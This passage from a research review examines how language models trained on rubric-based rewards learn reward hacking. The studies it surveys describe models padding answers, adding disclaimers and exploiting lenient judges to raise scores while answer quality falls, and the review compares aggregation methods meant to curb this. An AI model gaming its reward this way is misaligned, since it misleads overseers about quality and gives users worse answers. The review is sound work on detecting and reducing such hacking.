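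| Area | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Pairs in which judges preferred the untrained model (DeepSeek / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 66% / 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1% / 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24% / 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0% / 1% |

Medicine had the largest loss and the largest reward for merely naming an item, as the argument about easily met criteria predicts. Science rubrics require work that a model can't fake by mentioning a term, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. Naming an item therefore earned nothing in science, but appropriateness still fell. The researchers attribute this to the reward for extra material, even when it is correct and relevant.

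Writing doesn't fit this explanation. Its rubrics gave more credit for extra material than the science rubrics did, but the answers improved on every measure. The researchers leave the reason open. The untrained model may have had more room to improve in writing, so training could improve many things at once. Its appropriateness score there was 38.9, the lowest of the four areas. Four areas are too few to tell, particularly as their rubrics also differ. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, and the others average between 27 and 32.

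The science results also show how much the choice of weights can matter after optimization, even when it made little difference in training. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model's whole answers in 262 of 300 pairs but gave them lower appropriateness scores. On the four criteria, the trained answers were slightly better at dealing with the main request, 14 to 18 points worse at fitting the user's situation, and about 35 points worse at avoiding unhelpful material, which counts for a quarter of the appropriateness score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to completeness when comparing whole answers, while GPT-5.6-luna evidently did not. Whether training helped or harmed the science model therefore depends on how much weight each quality gets.

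### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar reversal a few months earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with RubricHub rubrics, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

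The weak judge made many mistakes that the trained model learned to exploit. In the medical run, the three checking models unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met near the start of training, and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement, or treating something the answer only implied as if it were stated.

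A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with that judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
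|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria into "presence-based" criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and "absence-based" criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and absence-based criteria carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

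The finer categories give the best available picture of cheap and costly criteria within one rubric reward.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of total weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
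| Style and presentation | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Freedom from factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The researchers did not measure how hard each kind of criterion is to meet, but the easier ones appear to have improved more, as one would expect. "Consult a doctor" fits almost any medical answer, whereas a specific factual statement requires the model to know the fact. Disclaimers carried 8 percent of the weight but supplied about 22 percent of the total gain. Most of the harder criteria still improved, but more slowly. The exception was unwanted content, which became more common.

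Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, the model met more presence-based criteria when its answers were longer, with a correlation of 0.53, while absence-based criteria had no such relation with length. Longer answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no larger.

When judges rated the same model's answers without a rubric, its overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. HealthBench rubrics give more weight to absence-based criteria (22.5 percent), and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effect as consistent with that. But they used these rubrics only to score the finished model, and the judges rating without a rubric did not have them. The smaller decline in those ratings must therefore come from the prompts or from how the model answered them.

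### Missing criteria or the sum itself

According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubrics leave out important ways an answer can fail. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it could be bloated, misleading or subtly wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this and attributes the damage to adding up the criteria, because scoring the same words differently reduced it.

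Other experiments support the first view. They improved the criteria but still added them up. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote bad answers that earned full marks, and another repaired the rubric to catch them. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, an error the rubric did not check for. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) added criteria during training as new problems appeared, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over fixed rubrics written by people.

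The most useful evidence comes from an extra experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows what share of the original 28-point loss in appropriateness each change recovered.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Share of the loss recovered |
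|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | – |
| Weighted sum with the added criterion | 34.2 | 29% |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 38% |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 61% |
| One overall score with the added criterion | 44.1 | 64% |

Adding the missing criterion helped about as much as grouping the existing ones, and combining the two changes helped nearly twice as much as either alone. If both had fixed the same fault, the second would have added little. Leaving out the criterion and using a weighted sum therefore seem to be largely separate faults with effects of similar size, at least for this model in medicine.

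Both comparisons have weaknesses. The added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so some improvement on them was to be expected. It also carried as much weight as roughly 6 to 15 ordinary criteria in a 30-item rubric, and the training judge applied it badly. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the untrained answers that had failed the criterion and found 52 percent of the failures unjustified. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging padding.

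The experiment with one overall score also tests more than summing. A judge giving an overall score took off 4.5 points for a needless test, although no criterion forbade it. The judge was evidently applying standards that weren't on the list, in effect supplying missing criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewording them is a cleaner test. All three of its seeds beat all three seeds of the weighted sum, so summing does cause part of the damage. In science, though, grouping recovered only about 3 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

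The results of Mahmoud and colleagues fit the missing-criteria explanation better. Conciseness, which the rubrics hardly covered, had the largest drop in their ratings, while most of the criteria in the rubrics improved. But they acknowledge that they ran each experiment with only one seed and didn't change the rubrics to test their explanation.

A lenient judge is a third cause, and both sides of the dispute give it too little weight. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent. Under such judges, an answer without the required content earns nearly the same marks on those criteria as a good one, however a developer combines them. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weak training judge with the strong one, the decline in overall quality shrank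 from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same training judge in all its rubric experiments, so its controls can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from the judge.

### Do the criteria stop moving together?

These studies report average levels of criteria, such as the share of answers with a disclaimer. They show that some criteria were neglected or improved more slowly, but not that the criteria became less correlated. A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured correlations between rubric criteria both before and after training.

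Rubric criteria correlate positively in ordinary answers. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 reports by three AI systems on five criteria and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.74, averaging about 0.60. If five criteria all correlate at 0.60, tripling the weight of one produces a score that still correlates at 0.98 with the equally weighted score. So the flat maximum, where moderate changes to the weights have little effect on how answers rank, applies before anyone trains on the rubric.

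*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the parts of a reward for general helpfulness had an average correlation of 0.82 in a model trained with GRPO. Criteria can therefore be strongly correlated after optimization, but the paper gives no figure from before training to compare with. The calculation also pools answers to many prompts. If some prompts are easier than others, all the parts will be high on the easy ones, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the parts are weakly correlated among answers to a single prompt.

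Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tracked correlations between rewards while training a model to call software tools. Their published averages imply a correlation of about 0.65 between the format and accuracy rewards in the simplest setting, but the researchers had tied the two together by setting the format reward to zero whenever the tool call was inaccurate. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) split rubrics into random halves and measured how similarly the halves ranked answers during training. The paper used this measurement to compare two ways of scoring, but comparing its values at the start and end of training would help show whether optimization weakens the correlations between criteria.

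For one pair of programming checks, we can work out the correlations from published levels. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of four sizes to write code, with a weight of 0.25 on running without errors and 0.60 on passing every test. A program can pass only if it runs. If a share r of programs run and a share p pass, the correlation between the two checks is therefore

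√[ p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)) ]

The table applies this to the models that the researchers trained with ordinary GRPO on the sum of seven rewards, including these two.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Programs that run | Programs that pass | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.4% → 87.7% | 1.8% → 3.1% | 0.11 → 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 75.4% → 84.2% | 3.1% → 6.6% | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| 3 | 77.6% → 83.8% | 7.5% → 12.3% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
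| 7 | 80.7% → 85.5% | 14.9% → 15.8% | 0.20 → 0.18 |

The correlation between the two checks hardly changed, even though training neglected the harder one. In the smallest model, the pass rate rose by 26 percentage points on the easier check and by little more than 1 on the harder one, which had more than twice the weight. The figures for passing programs are rough because there were only 228 test problems. The two checks also depend on each other and so can't become negatively correlated, which makes the result weak evidence about ordinary rubric criteria.

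Many rubric criteria might stay positively correlated because answer length affects them all in the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers met more criteria for disclaimers, lists and factual statements. Conciseness is the obvious exception, since answers that are much longer than others to the same prompt will tend to score higher on completeness and lower on conciseness. A study looking for decorrelation would do best to start with completeness and conciseness, and to compare answers to the same prompt.

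## Ways of combining criteria that limit compensation

Adding up a judge's marks is one way to turn them into a reward. In the medical experiments, the same criteria did less harm when the researchers scored them in groups. Several other methods also make it harder for points on an easy criterion to make up for a low score on a harder one. Some replace the sum, while others keep it and change the weights or the scores that go into it.

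### From the sum to the minimum

The sum and the minimum are the two ends of a family of averages called generalized means. For n criteria with scores of zero or more, the mean with exponent m is

M = [ (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ) / n ]^(1/m)

With m = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way an equal-weight sum does. As m approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At m = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as m falls further it approaches the lowest score.

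The table compares three results that the student with ten spare hours could achieve, written as points gained on the test and in grades. The last column gives the division of the ten hours that scores best under each rule, assuming as before that each test point takes one hour and each grade point takes four.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | Student's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (m = 1) | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | (10, 0) |
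| m = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | (8, 0.5) |
| Geometric mean (m → 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (5, 1.25) |
| Harmonic mean (m = −1) | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | (3.3, 1.7) |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The all-test result no longer ranks first once m drops below about 0.46, and the even split ranks first once m is below 0. Kaliszewski (2024) explains in *On non-Pareto efficiency* that if two options tie at one exponent, the more balanced one scores higher at any lower exponent.

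Under every rule except the minimum, the student still gains more on the test, which takes fewer hours per point. For m below 1, the test score rises 4^(1/(1 − m)) times as much as grades, so lowering m reduces the effect of the difference in hours without removing it. If the rule is a geometric mean with the weights as exponents, the student divides the hours in proportion to the weights, however many hours each point takes. A university that wants half of the time to go to coursework can therefore give it half of the weight, without knowing how hard coursework is.

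These rules can also pick compromises that no weighted sum would. The hypothetical bullet that scores 0.6 for stopping power and 0.45 for avoiding fatal injury loses to one rival or another under any weights, but it has the highest minimum score and the highest geometric mean.

One drawback of the geometric mean is that its ranking depends on where each scale starts. Adding one point to every score turns the three results into (11, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 3), whose products are 11, 10 and 9, so the all-test result now ranks first. A sum gives the same ranking wherever the scales start. The geometric mean also doesn't work with standardized scores, because half of them are negative.

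The Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, uses a geometric mean. In Kaliszewski's data for the top twenty countries in 2022, an ordinary average would give the same top ten in the same order, because no country scores below 0.83 on any criterion. Ranking countries by their lowest score instead moves Hong Kong from fourth place to fourteenth, because of its education score, and the United Kingdom from eighteenth to seventh. Kaliszewski also proposes stricter rules that deduct points for imbalance. The most extreme rule subtracts the average score from the lowest, which seems too strict, since a student with no points on either of two criteria would tie with one who has 2 on both.

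Selecting by the minimum amounts to setting the same cut-off on every criterion, and separate cut-offs lower the correlation among the selected much less than a cut-off on the sum does. In an ordinary pool, selecting by the minimum loses little. If test scores and grades correlate at 0.5 and the university values them equally, admitting the top tenth by each applicant's weaker score brings 96 percent of the gain from admitting by the sum.

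### Credit only for a complete group

When a judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, the minimum and the geometric mean are both 1 if every criterion is met and 0 otherwise. Conjunctive scoring applies this rule within each group of criteria, then adds up the group scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* works out the incentive. Let pⱼ be the chance that an answer meets criterion j, let W be the group's share of the total weight, and suppose that the criteria are independent. The gain in expected reward from a small increase in pᵢ is then

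W × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Suppose three criteria are worth 10 points each. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points always adds 1 point to the expected reward. If the three form a group that earns its 30 points only when all of them are met, the same improvement adds 2.4 points when the model meets each of the others 90 percent of the time, but only 0.12 points when it meets each of them 20 percent of the time. Grouping n equally weighted criteria strengthens the incentive to meet one of them only if the chance of meeting all the others is above 1/n.

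Within a group, the incentive is strongest for the criterion that the model meets least often. If a model includes a hydration reminder in 90 percent of its answers and a correct referral in 30 percent, an extra percentage point on the referral is worth three times as much as one on the reminder. The reminder may still be the better target if improving the referral rate by a point takes more than three times the effort.

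The main drawback is a sparse signal, since GRPO learns nothing from a set of answers with identical rewards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the chance that G answers all receive the same all-or-nothing reward as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is each answer's chance of success. If a model meets each of ten independent criteria 70 percent of the time, it meets all ten less than 3 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of sets of eight answers provide no signal. For a group of three such criteria, the figure is under 4 percent.

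*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the extreme case by putting all of a medical rubric's criteria into one group. In about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward. The trained model's appropriateness was the same as with two to five groups, but the loss of signal modestly lowered its coverage, from 35.0 to 33.5. Using several groups allows some compensation again, because an answer can make up for failing one group by completing another.

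Judging errors can also accumulate. If a judge wrongly rejects one in ten criteria that an answer meets, and a program gives credit for a group only when every criterion in it is marked as met, an answer that meets all four criteria in a group loses its credit 34 percent of the time. The medical experiments avoided this by having the judge give a single verdict on each group.

### Credit that depends on prerequisites

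Some criteria only deserve credit if the answer meets another one. Citing evidence, for example, is worth little if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model map such relations within each rubric before training. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its credit becomes

judge's score × [g + (1 − g)λ]

where g is the estimated chance that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. A third kind, with λ = 0, covers criteria that apply only in certain situations, such as a penalty for leaving out caveats when an answer gives medical advice.

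The facts are a strong prerequisite for the use of evidence. If the judge scores the use of evidence 0.9 but the facts only 0.1, the credit for evidence falls to 0.25. If the facts also score 0.9, the credit is 0.83. Compensation therefore stops only where it makes no sense, and the scores for unrelated criteria are still added together.

The researchers trained two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tasks.

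| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit at all without the prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Reduced credit without the prerequisite | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict version did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid partial credit whenever the judge makes a mistake about a prerequisite. In 300 human-labeled cases, the softer rule removed 88 percent of the undeserved credit and kept 65 percent of the deserved credit, while the strict rule kept 23 percent of the deserved credit.

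Rewriting the criteria but still adding them up (the third row) achieved a little over half of the improvement, so much of the problem lay in the criteria themselves. The method also depends on a good map of prerequisites. With randomly rearranged links, the Qwen model scored slightly lower on the medical task than it did with the plain sum. A human check found that 92 percent of the real links sampled were valid, but it didn't look for missing ones.

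### Minimum standards and adjustable weights

A minimum standard prevents compensation only below the minimum. If the university requires a gain of 1 point in grades and otherwise adds up the points, the student whose effort per point is constant gains 6 on the test and exactly 1 in grades. The university gets the required gain in grades, but no more, however much effort that gain takes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) applies such a standard to models that answer questions about images. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The method also changed how the judge worked and how the marks were scaled, so these results don't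 show how much the standard itself contributed.

Giving every answer below the standard a reward of zero doesn't distinguish near misses from worse failures. An alternative is to raise a criterion's weight while its score is below a target and lower the weight once the score is above it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training it to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The paper used an average of other automatic measures of wording quality and variety as a substitute for human judgment.

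When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward level at which the score began to fall the "proxy point". To find the best levels for the two rewards together, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from these runs and located its peak. The peak was not at the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. Training toward the joint levels gave better results than training toward the separate ones, and targets 10 percent higher or lower did worse.

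Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behavior while steering both rewards to their targets. A weight could become negative if its reward rose above its target. This method beat the best fixed weights they found in ten trial runs, and it kept its advantage when they trained for three times as long. A version that set only minimum levels did slightly worse by the end, perhaps because the intent reward kept rising past its useful level. Setting a maximum can therefore matter as well as setting a minimum. For example, if the student earned nothing for test points beyond the fifth, the other five hours would go to coursework.

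Moskovitz and colleagues needed repeated access to the evaluation score to set the targets, which would be expensive if people had to provide it. They also tested only two rewards on one task.

Later researchers have mostly used constraints to make language models as helpful as possible while limiting harmful content. The adjustable weights in these methods can oscillate, a problem that Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. The student with constant costs shows why this happens. All ten hours switch from one criterion to the other when grades count for four times as much as the test, so a weight that adjusts to the result keeps crossing that point. The average over time may be right even though the student never divides the hours correctly. This matters because a developer releases the model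 from the end of training, not the average.

Li and colleagues adjust both the model and the weights using a prediction of the next step, which reduces the swings. They prove that this method settles on the best solution if training can reach every possible pattern of answers. Training a real model can't do that, so the method settles near the best solution instead.

The constraints in this work apply to the average over all answers, so good answers to some prompts can still make up for harmful answers to others.

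### Rewards that level off

Another approach keeps the sum but reduces the value of further gains on a criterion that is already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from rewards that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. The difference between two answers' rewards gives the odds that people prefer one to the other. For each quality, the researchers pick a reference answer that is good enough and replace the reward r with

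u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each new reward is the logarithm of the chance that people prefer the answer to the reference on one quality. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so if people's judgments of each quality are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good enough on every quality. The sum ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of the individual chances.

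Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. A second answer has a 45 percent chance on one criterion and a 99 percent chance on the other. Their original rewards have equal sums, because going from 90 to 99 percent adds as much reward as going from 45 to 90. After the transformation, the balanced answer scores higher, since 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99.

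The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. An answer succeeded if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards produced more successes than the best weighted sum of the original rewards, however far training moved the model from its starting point. The transformed rewards also did better when the researchers simply picked the best of up to 191 answers. Some advantage was likely because the success measure favors balance by design. But the transformation also made the model less prone to formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the original rewards had encouraged.

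The method only works well with a suitable reference. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the answers are good, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Using a single reference value for all prompts gave worse results than using the untransformed rewards. In the experiments that combined both qualities, Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the median or the 75th percentile of the original model's answers.

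### Leaving out criteria at random

A model can also exploit a rubric because the criteria stay the same at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of each rubric at each step and score all answers to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and tested the models on other questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

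Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Medicine: none / 30% / 50% left out | Science: none / 30% / 50% left out |
|---|---|---|
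| 8 | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout usually helped, though each figure comes from a single run and some of the gains are small. It mainly slowed the decline. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped at each step. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. For instance, the share of comparison criteria that the largest science model met rose from 42 to 56 percent, while the share of example criteria it met rose from 60 to 63 percent.

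It is less clear why this works, because dropout leaves the average incentive of the sum almost unchanged. A criterion that is easy to satisfy still adds as many points per unit of effort, relative to the others, as before. Dropout does add noise, especially for answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. If one answer leads by 10 points on one criterion and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria, the first answer's signal has ten times the variance of the second's. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

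Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results in both areas at every model size. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0 for the largest medical model, worse than making no change.

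### Less weight on what people can manipulate

Economists have studied how to set the weights when the aim is to learn about people who can manipulate their scores. Suppose an applicant's test score is the sum of ability and manipulation, and manipulation equals the test's weight w times the applicant's skill at gaming tests. Ability and gaming skill are independent and vary equally. If the university uses w times the score to estimate ability, after correcting for the average amount of manipulation, the variance of its error is

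(1 − w)² + w⁴

as a share of the variance in ability. With full weight on the score, the error is 1, as large as if the university ignored the test. One might instead look for the weight that best fits the scores that applicants produce in response to it. That weight is 0.68, and the error is 0.32. But a weight of 0.59 does better still, with an error of 0.29, because applicants manipulate less when the test counts for less.

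*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) makes the general case for committing to a rule that responds less to the data than the best-fitting rule would. It also describes related work by Ball in 2020, which extends the idea to several criteria and finds that, under certain conditions, all of them should get less weight. The Kenyan loan experiment tested a similar adjustment using measured costs of manipulation.

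The commitment is hard to keep. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74, so the university will be tempted to raise the weight it uses. If applicants expect that, they will manipulate more from the start.

This remedy changes how much one criterion can make up for another, but it still adds the criteria together. It makes the scores more informative to the university but doesn't guarantee a minimum level on any criterion.

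### Where the sum is the better rule

A sum is easy to inspect. Bansal and colleagues point out that a developer can trace a low reward to the criteria that caused it. An applicant can also see how many points each improvement would add, whereas under conjunctive scoring the gain depends on everything else in the group.

A weighted sum also gives a model something to learn from when every answer fails. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries to improve results. When the reward recorded only whether the search succeeded, it differed within 6.5 percent of the sets of eight attempts. When they combined a graded search score with a weighted sum of four rubric criteria, the reward differed within 44 percent of sets, and the trained model found the right passages up to 6 percent more often. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that rubric scores differed between attempts in 32 to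 42 percent of the sets where a reward for the final result alone gave no signal. These comparisons show the value of partial credit, which the softer alternatives to a sum also give.

The strongest reason to keep the weighted sum is that some criteria are substitutes. When a research question calls for a broad answer, one relevant finding can reasonably make up for a missing one. On a benchmark of such questions, the sum scored slightly higher than the grouped rubrics of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, with 62.9 against 61.1 for the smaller model and 65.8 against 64.9 for the larger one.

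Limiting compensation can lose much of the value in such cases. If a point on the test is truly worth as much to the university as a point in grades, scoring by the minimum would lead the student to gain 2 points on each, for a total of 4, instead of 10 on the test, and the university would lose 60 percent of the value.
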